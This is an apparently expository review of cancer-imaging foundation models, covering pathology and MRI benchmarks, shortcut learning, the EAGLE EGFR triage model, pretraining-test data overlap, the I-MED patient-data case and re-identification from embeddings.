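Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, compared 19 pathology models on 31 tasks in lung, bowel, stomach and breast cancer. They left the models unchanged and trained the pooling networks and classifiers on slides from TCGA. They then tested these predictors on patients from CPTAC, a separate US research programme, and from collections in Germany, Switzerland and Italy. None of the models had been pretrained on images from the test collections, so the validation was fully external.

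| Type of task | Tasks | Highest average AUC | Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue form, such as cancer subtype | 5 | CONCH, 0.77 | Virchow2 and DinoSSLPath, 0.76 |
| Molecular markers | 19 | CONCH and Virchow2, 0.73 | Prov-GigaPath, 0.72 |
| Prognosis | 7 | CONCH, 0.63 | Virchow2 and BiomedCLIP, 0.61 |

In the "prognosis" tasks, models predicted whether the cancer had already spread to lymph nodes or distant organs, rather than survival. Such spread is hard to detect from a slide of the original tumour.

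The choice of pooling network made little difference. Attention-based pooling scored 0.01 lower on average than a transformer, a more elaborate network. For a few models, the attention maps sometimes highlighted pen marks, a potential shortcut. The marks were on 90% of the slides sampled from DACHS, a large German bowel cancer study, but they were equally common in both classes, so they did not distort these results.

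#### Which markers the models predicted

Performance differs widely between markers, which the averages do not show. At least one model reached an AUC above 0.75 on 15 of the 31 tasks. In the preprint of the benchmark, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024) also count the errors made at a cut-off of 0.5 by CONCH alone and by an ensemble that averages the predictions of four models. The last column of the table, calculated from their patient numbers, gives the errors from assigning every patient the more common answer.

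| Marker, cancer and test group | Patients (positive) | CONCH | Ensemble | Same answer for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oestrogen receptor gene activity, breast, CPTAC | 120 (79) | 37 | 24 | 41 |
| MSI, bowel, DACHS | 2,046 (210) | 228 | 199 | 210 |
| MSI, stomach, Bern | 304 (43) | 48 | 38 | 43 |
| *EGFR* mutation, lung, CPTAC | 106 (34) | 44 | 30 | 34 |
| *BRAF* mutation, bowel, DACHS | 2,081 (151) | 702 | 314 | 151 |
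| *KRAS* mutation, bowel, DACHS | 2,074 (677) | 1,233 | 1,321 | 677 |

The ensemble predicted oestrogen receptor activity well. Its small lead on MSI is better than it looks, because predicting that no patient has a rare marker produces few errors. A useful test with 80% sensitivity and 92% specificity would make about 190 errors on the DACHS patients, close to the ensemble's 199.

On *BRAF* and *KRAS*, both CONCH and the ensemble made far more errors than the trivial rule. The *KRAS* predictors came close to the 1,397 errors that would result from calling every tumour mutated, so part of the problem was probably that the cut-off did not suit the new patients. A predictor can have a reasonable AUC despite a poor cut-off, but a hospital that installed one of these predictors as supplied would still get the errors.

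#### Few positive cases

Foundation models are supposed to help most with rare markers. Neidlinger and colleagues looked separately at tasks where at most 15% of the training patients were positive, including *EGFR* mutation in lung cancer and Epstein–Barr virus in stomach cancer. Prov-GigaPath had the highest average AUC, 0.74, ahead of Virchow (0.73) and CONCH (0.72). These scores are similar to the average for all molecular markers, so rarity alone did not make the predictions much worse.

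The benchmark included only markers with at least ten positive patients in both the training and test data. The preprint lists several clinically relevant markers that had too few positive patients. For example, TCGA had five stomach cancers with an *NTRK1* mutation, and none of the 106 CPTAC lung cancers had a *MET* mutation.

In further tests with 300, 150 and 75 training patients, CONCH lost most of its advantage over other models, and all the models' performance fell by similar amounts. With 150 patients, PRISM, which pools tiles with a network itself pretrained on whole slides, performed best on more tasks than any other model.

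### Pretraining on molecular profiles

Adding molecular data to pretraining might help if a network learns too little about genes from images alone. THREADS, described in the preprint *Molecular-driven Foundation Model for Oncologic Pathology* (2025), was pretrained on 47,171 stained tissue sections, each paired with data on the tumour's genes or on how active they were. Pretraining aligns the embedding of the whole slide with the molecular profile, and the finished model produces an embedding from the slide alone.

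The preprint tested THREADS on 54 tasks. The journal version, *A multimodal foundation model for molecular and morphologic data in oncology* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Cancer*, November 2026), tested it on 107 and reported that it consistently beat leading whole-slide models and supervised baselines, needed few labels and transferred well to outside patients.

Other whole-slide models are a fairly weak baseline for THREADS. Neidlinger and colleagues passed tile embeddings through four pretrained slide-level networks and generally got worse results than when they trained a new pooling network on the original tile embeddings. A strong tile model such as Virchow2, combined with a newly trained pooling network, is a more demanding comparison.

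A molecular profile contains all of a tumour's measured alterations at once, so if two mutations nearly always occur together, a network can match slides to profiles without learning to tell the mutations apart.

### Predicting IDH mutation from brain MRI

Mutations can also affect how a tumour looks on a scan. Doctors classify gliomas, a group of brain tumours, partly by whether they have a mutation in an IDH gene. The mutation indicates a better prognosis and affects treatment, but confirming it requires tissue from the brain, so a prediction from MRI would be valuable.

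*A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (Hollet, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained image networks with linear probes on four public glioma datasets. It also tested 214 radiomics features with two classifiers, logistic regression and TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of numbers rather than images.

Radiomics outperformed the image networks on held-out patients from the same datasets. Using radiomics features, TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.92 and logistic regression 0.88. The best image networks were BiomedCLIP (0.85), pretrained on biomedical images and captions, and BrainDINO (0.82), pretrained on brain MRI. Two other networks pretrained on MRI did worse than radiomics on every dataset.

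The models ranked differently on an outside group of 123 patients, most of whom had already had surgery. BiomedCLIP and BrainDINO reached 0.74, while the radiomics models fell further. Only about 12 of these patients had the mutation, so the evidence for the new ranking is weak. TabPFN's probabilities remained the best calibrated.

#### How much grade could explain

A model could score well at predicting IDH mutations by recognising tumour grade, because the mutations are much more common in lower-grade gliomas, which look different on MRI. The benchmark does not include a comparison with grade alone, but its patient counts allow a rough estimate. In the San Francisco dataset, 99 of 494 tumours were grade 2 or 3, and 21% of all the tumours had the mutation. The paper does not report how many of the mutated tumours were grade 4, but in the two datasets with only grade 4 tumours, 3.1% and 9.8%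 had the mutation. If the rate among San Francisco's grade 4 tumours was in that range, predicting the mutation only from whether a tumour was grade 4 would give an AUC between 0.77 and 0.93.

Every tumour in the Pennsylvania dataset was grade 4, so a model could not use grade to predict IDH mutations there. TabPFN's AUC on this dataset cannot have been much below 0.87, because its scores across the four datasets had a standard deviation of only 0.03. This suggests that radiomics captures something about IDH besides grade. But only 16 patients in the dataset had the mutation, so each test group contained just two or three of them.

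### The company a mutation keeps

Slides have the same problem, and grade is again an easy cue. *HERO* (2026), which compares seven pathology models on 39 tasks, reports a best average score of 0.948 for grading but 0.702 for mutations. The gap is large, although the scores are not strictly comparable because the measure depends on the task.

Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined shortcut learning in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, using more than 8,000 samples of breast, bowel, lung and endometrial cancer. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* summarises the results. In bowel cancer, for example, *BRAF* mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), so a model can predict *BRAF* mutations partly by recognising MSI.

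A hypothetical group of 1,000 bowel cancers shows how far this could take a model:

| | *BRAF* mutated | *BRAF* not mutated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSI | 50 | 50 |
| No MSI | 45 | 855 |

Suppose a program detects MSI perfectly but cannot detect *BRAF* mutations directly. If it reports a *BRAF* mutation whenever it finds MSI, it catches 53% of the mutations and correctly reports no mutation in 94% of the other tumours. Its AUC is 0.74, about the same as the best average for molecular markers in the Neidlinger benchmark. A stratified test would reveal the problem by scoring the 100 tumours with MSI separately from the 900 without it. Within each group, the program gives every patient the same answer, so its AUC is 0.5 in both.

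Dawood and colleagues ran stratified tests of this kind on real models, for example within high-grade breast cancers only or within tumours with MSI only, and accuracy fell substantially. Even without stratification, the models in some tasks were only slightly more accurate than tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record (just over 80% versus about 75%).

The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the team's warning that confusing MSI with *BRAF* "would misguide treatment selection", since the two call for different drugs. A model that relies on this shortcut will also miss more *BRAF* mutations at a hospital where patients have them without MSI more often than the training patients did.

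A model's performance can drop in a stratified test even if the model doesn't rely on a spurious cue. If a mutation causes tumours to become high-grade, grade is a real effect of the mutation, and comparing only high-grade tumours hides that effect. But doctors already know the grade, so a useful model has to add information beyond it, much as a survival marker has to add information beyond tumour volume.

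Minhas concludes that these tools should not replace molecular tests but may help with screening and triage. The most thoroughly tested mutation model was built for triage.

### EAGLE and *EGFR* in lung cancer

Patients whose lung cancer has an *EGFR* mutation usually do better if their first treatment is a drug that targets it rather than chemotherapy or immunotherapy. At Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer centre in New York, laboratories first run a rapid DNA test that takes about two days, then a full sequencing panel that takes two to three weeks. Both tests use tissue from the same tiny biopsy, and up to a quarter of cases end up with too little tissue for sequencing.

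*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting *EGFR* status from the slide first and skipping the rapid test when the prediction is clear. Sequencing would still follow.

The EAGLE model starts from Prov-GigaPath, a foundation model with 1.1 billion weights that turns each tile into 1,536 numbers, and adds attention-based pooling and a linear classifier. Unlike the predictors in the Neidlinger benchmark, EAGLE was fine-tuned end to end, including the foundation model, on 5,174 MSK slides. Fine-tuning took about nine hours on 24 high-end chips, but the finished model processes a slide in about a minute on a consumer graphics card. Another important difference is that EAGLE had much more training data, since TCGA has only 50 lung cancer patients with an *EGFR* mutation.

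| Test group | Slide images | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSK, held out | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 294 | 0.870 |
| Sahlgrenska, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |

The paper's main external AUC is 0.870 on 1,484 slides. That total counts the Mount Sinai slides up to three times, because the team rescanned them on other machines, and the Munich images come from only 41 patients. The simple average AUC across the four outside sources is 0.83. The AUC was lowest in the two European groups, which are too small to measure the drop precisely.

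Within MSK, the AUC was 0.90 for samples from the original lung tumour but 0.75 for metastases, so the team restricted the proposed use to original tumours. Accuracy also tended to rise with the amount of tissue on the slide.

Campanella and colleagues credit the foundation model for EAGLE's ability to generalise, and compare its results with those of an older network, which had an AUC of 0.826. But the older network was tested on different patients, and the interval around its AUC was wide, from 0.628 to 0.979. The paper doesn't describe comparing EAGLE with the same design trained from random weights, or with predictions based on clinical facts such as smoking history.

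#### Two cut-offs and a silent trial

EAGLE uses two cut-offs. Patients who score below the lower one are classed as negative and those who score above the upper one as positive, and neither group needs the rapid test. Patients in between still have the rapid test. The team used 374 earlier samples to choose three pairs of cut-offs, aiming for the combined procedure to do about as well as the rapid test alone.

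They then ran a silent trial at MSK from May to August 2024. On 197 samples from original tumours, EAGLE's AUC was 0.890, with sequencing as the reference. This table gives the trial results for the combined procedure:

| Lower and upper cut-off | Rapid tests avoided | Negative results that were correct | Positive results that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
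| 0.023 and 0.997 | 37% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |

For the rapid test alone, on 1,685 earlier MSK patients, the figures were 95.4% for negative results and 98.8% for positive ones.

This is much stronger evidence than most imaging models have, because EAGLE's accuracy held up on slides made after the team finished the model. But 197 patients is a small sample. With the third pair of cut-offs, the 95% interval for correct negative results runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the procedure could be somewhat worse than the rapid test. The published intervals for positive results are evidently a mistake, because they repeat those for negative results, and one has an upper limit of 99.3%, below its estimate of 100%.

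The cut-offs may also not hold across scanners. When the team scanned the same Mount Sinai slides on different machines, the correlation between EAGLE's scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. Scores can correlate well and still fall on different sides of a cut-off as extreme as 0.995, so each hospital would need to check the cut-offs on its own scanner.

### What an error would mean for a patient

The rapid test's figures imply that about 37% of the MSK patients had an *EGFR* mutation. Assuming the same rate, the results from the 374 earlier samples translate roughly as follows for the third pair of cut-offs:

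| Per 1,000 patients | Rapid test for everyone | EAGLE first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid tests | 1,000 | 567 |
| Mutations found before sequencing | 339 | 337 |
| Mutations missed before sequencing | 30 | 32 |
| False positives | 4 | 7 |

A false negative does limited harm if doctors wait for sequencing, which finds the mutation about 18 days after the laboratory receives the order. The patient only loses the chance of an earlier answer from the rapid test. The harm is greater if doctors trust the negative result and start chemotherapy or immunotherapy immediately. Campanella and colleagues present starting treatment immediately after a negative result as a benefit of EAGLE for hospitals without rapid tests. If sequencing then fails for lack of tissue, doctors may never discover the error.

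The trial cannot show how often that would happen, because it used sequencing results to judge EAGLE. EAGLE is also likely to do worst on samples that are too small to sequence. Among mutated tumours with low scores, the team found samples that were mostly blood, loose cells without tissue structure, and tumours with an unusual appearance.

A false positive from EAGLE should not lead to the wrong drug, because EAGLE cannot tell which *EGFR* mutation a tumour has, and doctors need sequencing to choose between the targeted drugs. But a patient who could have started chemotherapy loses time waiting for sequencing to confirm a mutation that isn't there. Some of the false-positive tumours had alterations in related genes, such as *ERBB2*, *MET* or *ROS1*, which fits the idea that the model detects the visible effects of a growth signal rather than the *EGFR* mutation itself.

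Even a correct positive result could delay treatment. A rapid test can identify a common *EGFR* mutation in two days. If doctors would have started treatment based on that result, a patient who skips the test because of a high EAGLE score waits about 16 days longer for sequencing results. A hospital could avoid this delay by skipping the rapid test only after low scores, but it would then save fewer tests.

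The main hoped-for benefit is that skipping the rapid test would leave more tissue for sequencing. This is plausible, but the silent trial could not measure it because every patient still had the rapid test.

### An independent test in Boston and Europe

*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) tested the released EAGLE model on archived slides. EAGLE had an AUC of 0.83 among 1,759 patients at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 0.81 among 339 in a European study. DeepGEM, which does not fine-tune its foundation model, scored 0.68 and 0.75. The team attributes EAGLE's higher scores to fine-tuning, although the two systems also had different training data.

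EAGLE's AUC fell to 0.66 on samples from the lining of the lung and to 0.68 in patients of Asian ancestry. The second result comes from only about 95 patients (interval 0.55 to 0.78), but it is a serious concern because 63% of them had an *EGFR* mutation. To check whether this high rate explained the drop, the team compared groups with equal mutation rates. The gap remained, with an AUC of 0.67 for Asian patients and 0.83 for European patients.

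With new cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.95, EAGLE would have avoided up to 57% of rapid tests at Dana-Farber. Rakaee and colleagues conclude that the two-cut-off strategy transferred well. About 95% of negative results were correct, about the same as for the rapid test at MSK. But only 25% of the Dana-Farber patients had a mutation, so negative results were more likely to be correct to begin with. Sensitivity was 84%, compared with 92% for the rapid test at MSK. A sensitivity of 84% means missing 69 of the 432 Dana-Farber patients with a mutation, while 92% would mean missing 35.

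In a group where 63% have the mutation, 22% of negative results would be wrong at the same 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The true figure could be higher for Asian patients, since the AUC was lower for them. A hospital with many such patients would need its own cut-offs, or might decide to give everyone the rapid test.

Campanella and colleagues say that definitive evidence requires a trial in which doctors see EAGLE's predictions and use them to guide care. Such a trial could randomly assign patients to the usual tests or to EAGLE first, then compare how long they wait for the right drug, how many start the wrong one and how often sequencing fails.

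## Where the training images come from

A test at an outside hospital, like EAGLE's in Boston, is convincing only if none of the patients were in the model's training data. This is hard to establish for a foundation model. The team that builds the predictor knows which patients it used for the clinical task, but the pretraining images usually came from another group, and the team has to rely on what that group disclosed.

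### What developers disclose

The table describes the pretraining images of five scan models and two pathology models. The Voco entry relies on the summary by Aerts and colleagues, and the Midnight entry relies on *OpenMidnight* (2026), a paper about a newer pathology model.

| Model | Pretraining images | Countries | Access | Exclusions and overlaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMCIB | 11,467 lesions, 2,312 patients, NIH Clinical Center | US | Public | Excludes the 5,051 lesions in its body-site task |
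| Models Genesis | 623 chest CT scans from LUNA16 | US | Public | Overlaps with tests on LUNA16 |
| CT-FM | 148,000 CT scans, 32,643 patients, 69 collections | Mostly US | Public | Includes sources of four TumorImagingBench datasets |
| Voco | 160,000 CT scans from 30 datasets | Not listed in the summary | Public | Not listed in the summary |
| Curia | 150,000 CT and MRI exams, one private hospital, 2019–2022 | Not named | Private | Tests use images from elsewhere |
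| Midnight | About 12,000 slides from TCGA | Mostly US | Public | Overlaps with tests on TCGA |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,189 slides | US | Private | Outsiders cannot check the slides |

Public pretraining data often overlaps with test data because researchers take both from the same few archives, but outsiders can find the overlap. A private archive is less likely to contain public test images, but outsiders can't confirm that or find out who the patients were. *OpenMidnight* adds that undisclosed data makes a model hard for others to reproduce.

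### Same images, same patients, same hospital

Pretraining and test data can overlap in three ways:

- **The same images.** The network has already processed the scan or slide on which somebody later tests it.
- **The same patients.** The network has processed another image of a person in the test, such as an earlier scan or a second slide of the same tumour.
- **The same hospital or collection.** The patients are different, but their images share a medical-centre signature.

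Pai and colleagues kept the lesions in FMCIB's body-site task out of pretraining. But they describe splitting the data by lesion, not by patient, and DeepLesion has about seven lesions per patient, so some people may have one lesion in the pretraining set and another in the test set. Everyone in both sets was also scanned at the same hospital.

Overlap is easiest to trace in TCGA because every slide's label contains codes for the hospital, the patient and the slide. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used these codes to look for overlap in datasets used to train and test models that answer written questions about slides. In one dataset, WSI-Bench, 83.1% of the test patients were also in the training set. In another, WSI-VQA, no patient was in both sets, but every hospital in the test set had also supplied training cases.

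### Models Genesis on LUNA16

Models Genesis is a clear case of overlap between pretraining and test images. Its developers pretrained it on 623 of the 888 scans in LUNA16. When Pai and colleagues compared FMCIB with other models on LUNA16 nodules, they left out Models Genesis because they considered its inclusion unfair. A year later, Aerts and colleagues, a team that included four of the same researchers, ranked it second on LUNA16 with an AUC of 0.806 and did not mention the overlap.

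If the nodules are spread evenly across the scans, the network had already processed about 475 of the 677 test nodules. The other 202 or so come from the same collection, so they still share hospitals with the training images.

Models Genesis was pretrained to repair corrupted images, without malignancy ratings, so it could not have memorised which nodules were malignant. But it may have learned to represent the fine detail of the scans it was pretrained on better than that of a new patient's scans. The benchmark would then overestimate how well its embeddings work in a new clinic.

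Models Genesis was not trained on the Duke screening scans, so they allow a rough check of whether overlap inflated its LUNA16 score. Its AUC on the Duke scans was 0.645, so it kept 47% of its LUNA16 margin over chance (an AUC of 0.5). FMCIB, which was trained on neither dataset, kept 45%. If overlap had greatly inflated the LUNA16 score of Models Genesis, its margin should have shrunk more than FMCIB's. It didn't, which suggests that the inflation was small, but the two datasets differ in so many ways that this comparison could miss a moderate effect. Scoring the nodules from the 265 unused LUNA16 scans separately would be a better check.

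### What CT-FM had already seen

CT-FM's developers took its pretraining scans from the Imaging Data Commons, which also hosts many of the datasets that researchers use for testing. In Pai, Hadzic and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography*, the supplement lists how many scans came from each collection. The list shows that the team did not exclude the following collections, which it later used to test CT-FM:

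| Collection | Scans in CT-FM's pretraining | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIDC-IDRI, the parent of LUNA16 | 974 | Malignancy of lung nodules |
| NSCLC-Radiomics (LUNG1) | 421 | Lung cancer survival |
| NSCLC-Radiogenomics (RADIO) | 427 | Lung cancer survival |
| C4KC-KiTS | 366 | Kidney cancer survival |
| RIDER Lung CT | 63 | Stability between repeat scans |

Excluding all five would have removed only 1.5% of the pretraining scans. When pretraining VoxelFM, Moreno-Aguado and colleagues did exclude every Cancer Imaging Archive dataset that they planned to use only for testing, and they used only the official training portion of two larger sources.

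Having seen the scans did not guarantee CT-FM a good score. It came second on RADIO but last on the kidney scans.

Another possible overlap is in CT-FM's own paper, which tests how well the model outlines tumours. Pretraining raised the Dice score for lung tumours from 0.532 to 0.609, but by less than 0.02 for two sets of liver tumours and not at all for pancreatic tumours. The 96 lung cancer patients came from the Cancer Imaging Archive and are probably also in RADIO. Leakage could explain why the lung score improved most, but so could the pretraining data, since a single lung screening trial supplied 87% of the scans. The intervals around the two lung scores also overlap heavily.

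### Copies of copies

Researchers often build large datasets by merging smaller ones, so a scan can end up in a pretraining set without the developers knowing. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) searched 565,000 three-dimensional images from 1,034 public datasets for duplicates. They used perceptual hashing, which computes a short code from what an image looks like, so copies usually get similar codes even if somebody has renamed or resaved the file. They found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images, or about one in nine of those searched. There are more pairs than images because a scan in four datasets forms six pairs.

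SuPreM, another model in TumorImagingBench, had probably trained on many of the scans in the benchmark's kidney dataset, on which it later came second. Its developers pretrained it on AbdomenAtlas 1.1. According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, that collection includes an older one, AbdomenCT-1K, which contains the public KiTS19 kidney tumour scans. The benchmark's kidney dataset comes from the same KiTS project.

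Still, overlap doesn't explain the ranking on the kidney scans, because Models Genesis came first after pretraining on lung scans alone.

Duplicates also make pretraining sets look larger and more varied than they are. CT-FM's 148,000 scans come from 32,643 patients, about 4.5 each on average, and 3,576 of the scans show a phantom, an object made for testing scanners. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that duplication can distort studies of whether more data improves a model.

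### How much overlap inflates a score

Overlap between labelled training data and test data can inflate scores. *AI slipping on tiles* (2019) found inflation of up to 41% when tiles from the same patient were in both the training and validation sets.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the effect for WSI-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about slides. They compared its accuracy on patients who were in its training data with its accuracy on patients who were not:

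| Questions | Patients seen in training | New patients | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About microscopic detail | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 points |
| About endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 points |
| About endometrial or colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 points |
| About diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 points |

The gap is always in the same direction, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the most reliable part of the result. But the four groups are not independent, because one contains another. Each gap is also very uncertain. For the diagnosis questions, a rough 95% interval is −12 to +19 points.

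This model had trained on text about the patients' slides, so it could have memorised answers. A network pretrained without labels has no answers to memorise, so its results are probably less inflated. But Zhang and colleagues say that leakage from pretraining has not been quantified.

*SRA* (2024) describes the closest experiment on TCGA slides. Its developers pretrained networks without labels on 300 kidney cancer slides from TCGA, then trained and tested a classifier on the same dataset. Their best network reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 76.9% to 81.6% for networks pretrained on many thousands of slides. Pretraining on a few relevant slides may work better than pretraining on many general ones, or the network may have benefited from seeing the test slides during pretraining. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, partly because the larger networks had also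 seen TCGA slides.

A crossover experiment could measure the inflation directly. Researchers would split the patients into halves A and B, keep another group for training the classifiers, and pretrain one network on each half. They would then test both networks on both halves:

inflation = ½ [(S_AA − S_BA) + (S_BB − S_AB)]

The first letter after S is the half used for pretraining, and the second is the half used for testing. For example, the network pretrained on half A might score 84% on half A and 80% on half B, while the network pretrained on half B scores 79% on half A and 83% on half B. The inflation would be ½ [(84 − 79) + (83 − 80)], or 4 percentage points. Each bracket compares the two networks on the same patients, so it doesn't matter if one half is easier. Averaging the brackets also cancels any overall advantage of one network.

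Until somebody runs such an experiment, the safest choice is a model that was not pretrained on the test archive. Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings*, used UNI2-h to predict the survival of TCGA patients because its developers had not pretrained it on TCGA.

### The I-MED scans

Private archives raise the question of whether hospitals and clinics may hand over images without asking the patients. The best-documented recent case, from Australia, involves general radiology rather than a cancer foundation model, but developers of cancer models can get images the same way.

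I-MED is Australia's largest medical imaging company, with 250 clinics that carry out more than 6 million procedures a year. In 2019 it partnered with the Sydney company Harrison.ai to set up Annalise.ai, which develops AI for radiology. In September 2024, the news site Crikey reported that Harrison.ai had trained its AI on I-MED patients' chest X-rays and that there was no public sign the patients had consented, according to Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI*.

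The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, began preliminary inquiries the day after the first reports. Its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025, shows that the transfer included CT and ultrasound scans as well as chest X-rays. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million imaging studies (the regulator gives no exact figure) and a similar number of written reports. I-MED did not notify the patients or ask for their consent.

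Under Australian privacy law, a company may generally use health information only for the purpose for which it collected the information or a directly related one, unless the patient consents. I-MED argued that this rule did not apply because the data no longer identified anyone. The case therefore depended on how well I-MED had de-identified the data. The company had:

- separated the data from its main records and scanned it with text-recognition software;
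- replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with codes;
- shifted dates by a random amount;
- merged unusual values into large groups, so that rare characteristics would not single anyone out;
- blacked out text inside each image and near its edges.

A contract also barred Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing the data on. The regulator's staff examined samples the companies supplied and found nothing that identified a patient. Annalise.ai had reported very few cases in which personal information had not been removed, and the companies deleted or de-identified that material.

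Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind concluded that the data was no longer legally personal information. Some risk of re-identification remained, but she considered it low enough and closed the inquiries without taking action. The inquiries were not a full investigation, and the OAIC says the report is not an endorsement of I-MED's practices and that the commissioner could still investigate them.

#### Whether patients should have been asked

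I-MED says in its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* that the project aimed to improve diagnosis and care and followed frameworks from the OAIC and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A practical argument for sharing de-identified data without consent is that contacting every past patient would be expensive, and the training images would represent patients less well if some groups refused more often than others.

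Critics object that patients had no reason to expect this use. I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with research bodies, but only 20% of Australians read and understand privacy policies, according to the University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans*. The article also says some angry patients were reportedly avoiding I-MED. Patients who put off scans because they distrust the clinic could suffer worse health, even if nobody ever identifies them.

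According to Yeni Şafak's *Australia's largest medical imaging provider under probe for data breach*, Harrison.ai reportedly wrote in a leaked email that consent and privacy were "not matters for Harrison to respond to". That left I-MED, which had not asked its patients for consent, as the only company answering for it.

De-identification makes it less likely that someone will learn a patient's diagnosis, but it does not address a patient's objection to a company using their scan to build a commercial product. Telling patients about this use at their appointment and letting them opt out would meet much of that objection and cost far less than seeking consent from each of them later. It would not help with scans already in the archive.

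The regulator's conclusion also depends on who holds the data. Under Australian law, the test is whether somebody could reasonably identify a patient in the setting where the data will be used. I-MED's contract and Annalise.ai's secure storage counted in the companies' favour, so the same files might fail that test if they were posted on a public website. The report does not consider whether a model could reveal anything about the patients whose scans were used to train it.

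### Recognising a patient from an embedding

A scan still shows distinctive features of a patient's body or tumour after the name is removed. Software can turn a head scan into a likeness of the patient's face, so Dancette and colleagues altered the faces in Curia's head scans as well as deleting identifying details from the files.

Embeddings can also help identify patients. Zhang and colleagues took TCGA patients with more than one slide, trained a linear probe on the embeddings of some slides, and used it to predict which patient each remaining slide came from. The probe was right 14.0% of the time with embeddings from CONCH and 20.3% with those from TITAN, a model that represents whole slides. These rates are 45 and 65 times chance, which implies about 320 candidate patients.

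The probe did not reveal anyone's name. An attacker would need another slide already linked to a patient to identify them this way. The risk is that someone could connect two supposedly anonymous datasets, one of which contains more personal details.

Much of the probe's success may come from recognising the hospital. If the 320 patients were spread evenly over 40 hospitals, a probe that identified the hospital and guessed among its eight patients would be right 12.5% of the time. The similarity scores also suggest this. On average, two TITAN embeddings from the same patient were 0.67 more similar than two from different hospitals, while two from different patients at the same hospital were 0.51 more similar. Some of that hospital similarity comes from cancer type, because patients with the same TCGA hospital code tend to have the same type of cancer.

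#### Recognition and memorisation

Memorisation means that a model retains information about particular training images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if a probe can identify patients from a model's embeddings, that is a sign that the model's undisclosed pretraining data overlapped with the test data. But two slides of the same tumour look alike, so a model could match them even if it was trained on neither.

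A better test would compare patients in the pretraining set with similar patients outside it. If the network recognised the first group more easily, that would be evidence of memorisation. The crossover experiment could provide this comparison too, because each half of the patients is new to one of the networks. Without this comparison, the results for CONCH and TITAN show that embeddings can link a patient's slides, but not that either model memorised them.

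A model that outputs only embeddings cannot reproduce a training image, but its embeddings still need protection because sharing them instead of scans does not make a hospital's patients anonymous.

### Who is missing

CT-FM's collection list gives the clearest figures on who is in a pretraining set. The US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) supplied 128,037 of its 148,000 scans. *Enrichment of the NLST and NSCLC-Radiomics computed tomography collections with AI-derived annotations* (2023) describes these as low-dose scans without contrast dye, taken at 33 institutions between 2002 and 2007. The trial enrolled older people with a history of heavy smoking. Most of CT-FM's pretraining scans are therefore about 20 years old and include few from young people or people who never smoked.

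By contrast, the pediatric collection contributed 296 scans (0.2%), and the five kidney cancer collections contributed 1,591 (1.1%). NLST also supplied more than half of SPECTRE's pretraining scans and some of VoxelFM's, so the three models share many gaps in their training data.

The test data is narrow too. Five of the six datasets in TumorImagingBench come from the United States and the other comes from Maastricht, so a model could do well on all six without being tested on patients in Africa, Asia or Latin America. EAGLE's lower accuracy for patients of Asian ancestry shows why that matters, although the cause of the gap is unknown.

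*Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of radiology foundation models. Of these, 34 covered a single part of the body, and 21 of those covered the brain. The review concludes that unrepresentative data and incomplete reporting are holding back clinical use. Developers often count images rather than patients, which makes it difficult to be more precise about the people in the data. CT-FM's list gives no ages, sexes or ancestries, so it cannot show which groups are underrepresented.

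### A usable provenance record

Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a standard record, called MAP, that accompanies a dataset and lists its origin, its known overlaps with other datasets and any duplicates already removed. The record is machine-readable, so a developer who merges 40 datasets doesn't have to search 40 papers. Zhang and colleagues would require developers to list every dataset used at each stage of training, to report how many test patients and hospitals appear in the training data, and to give separate scores for patients who are in that data and patients who are not.

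Neither proposal is enough by itself, because a record also has to show who the patients were and what permission covered the use of their images. This is what one entry might contain for the kidney scans in CT-FM:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Dataset and version | C4KC-KiTS, with the release used |
| Amount | 366 scans, with the number of patients |
| Origin | University of Minnesota Medical Center, 2010–2018 |
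| Patients | People who had all or part of a kidney removed for a tumour, with counts by age, sex and ancestry |
| Imaging | Scanner models, slice thickness and use of contrast dye |
| Permission | Licence, consent or the legal basis for not seeking it, and de-identification steps |
| Copies elsewhere | KiTS19, AbdomenCT-1K, AbdomenAtlas 1.1 |
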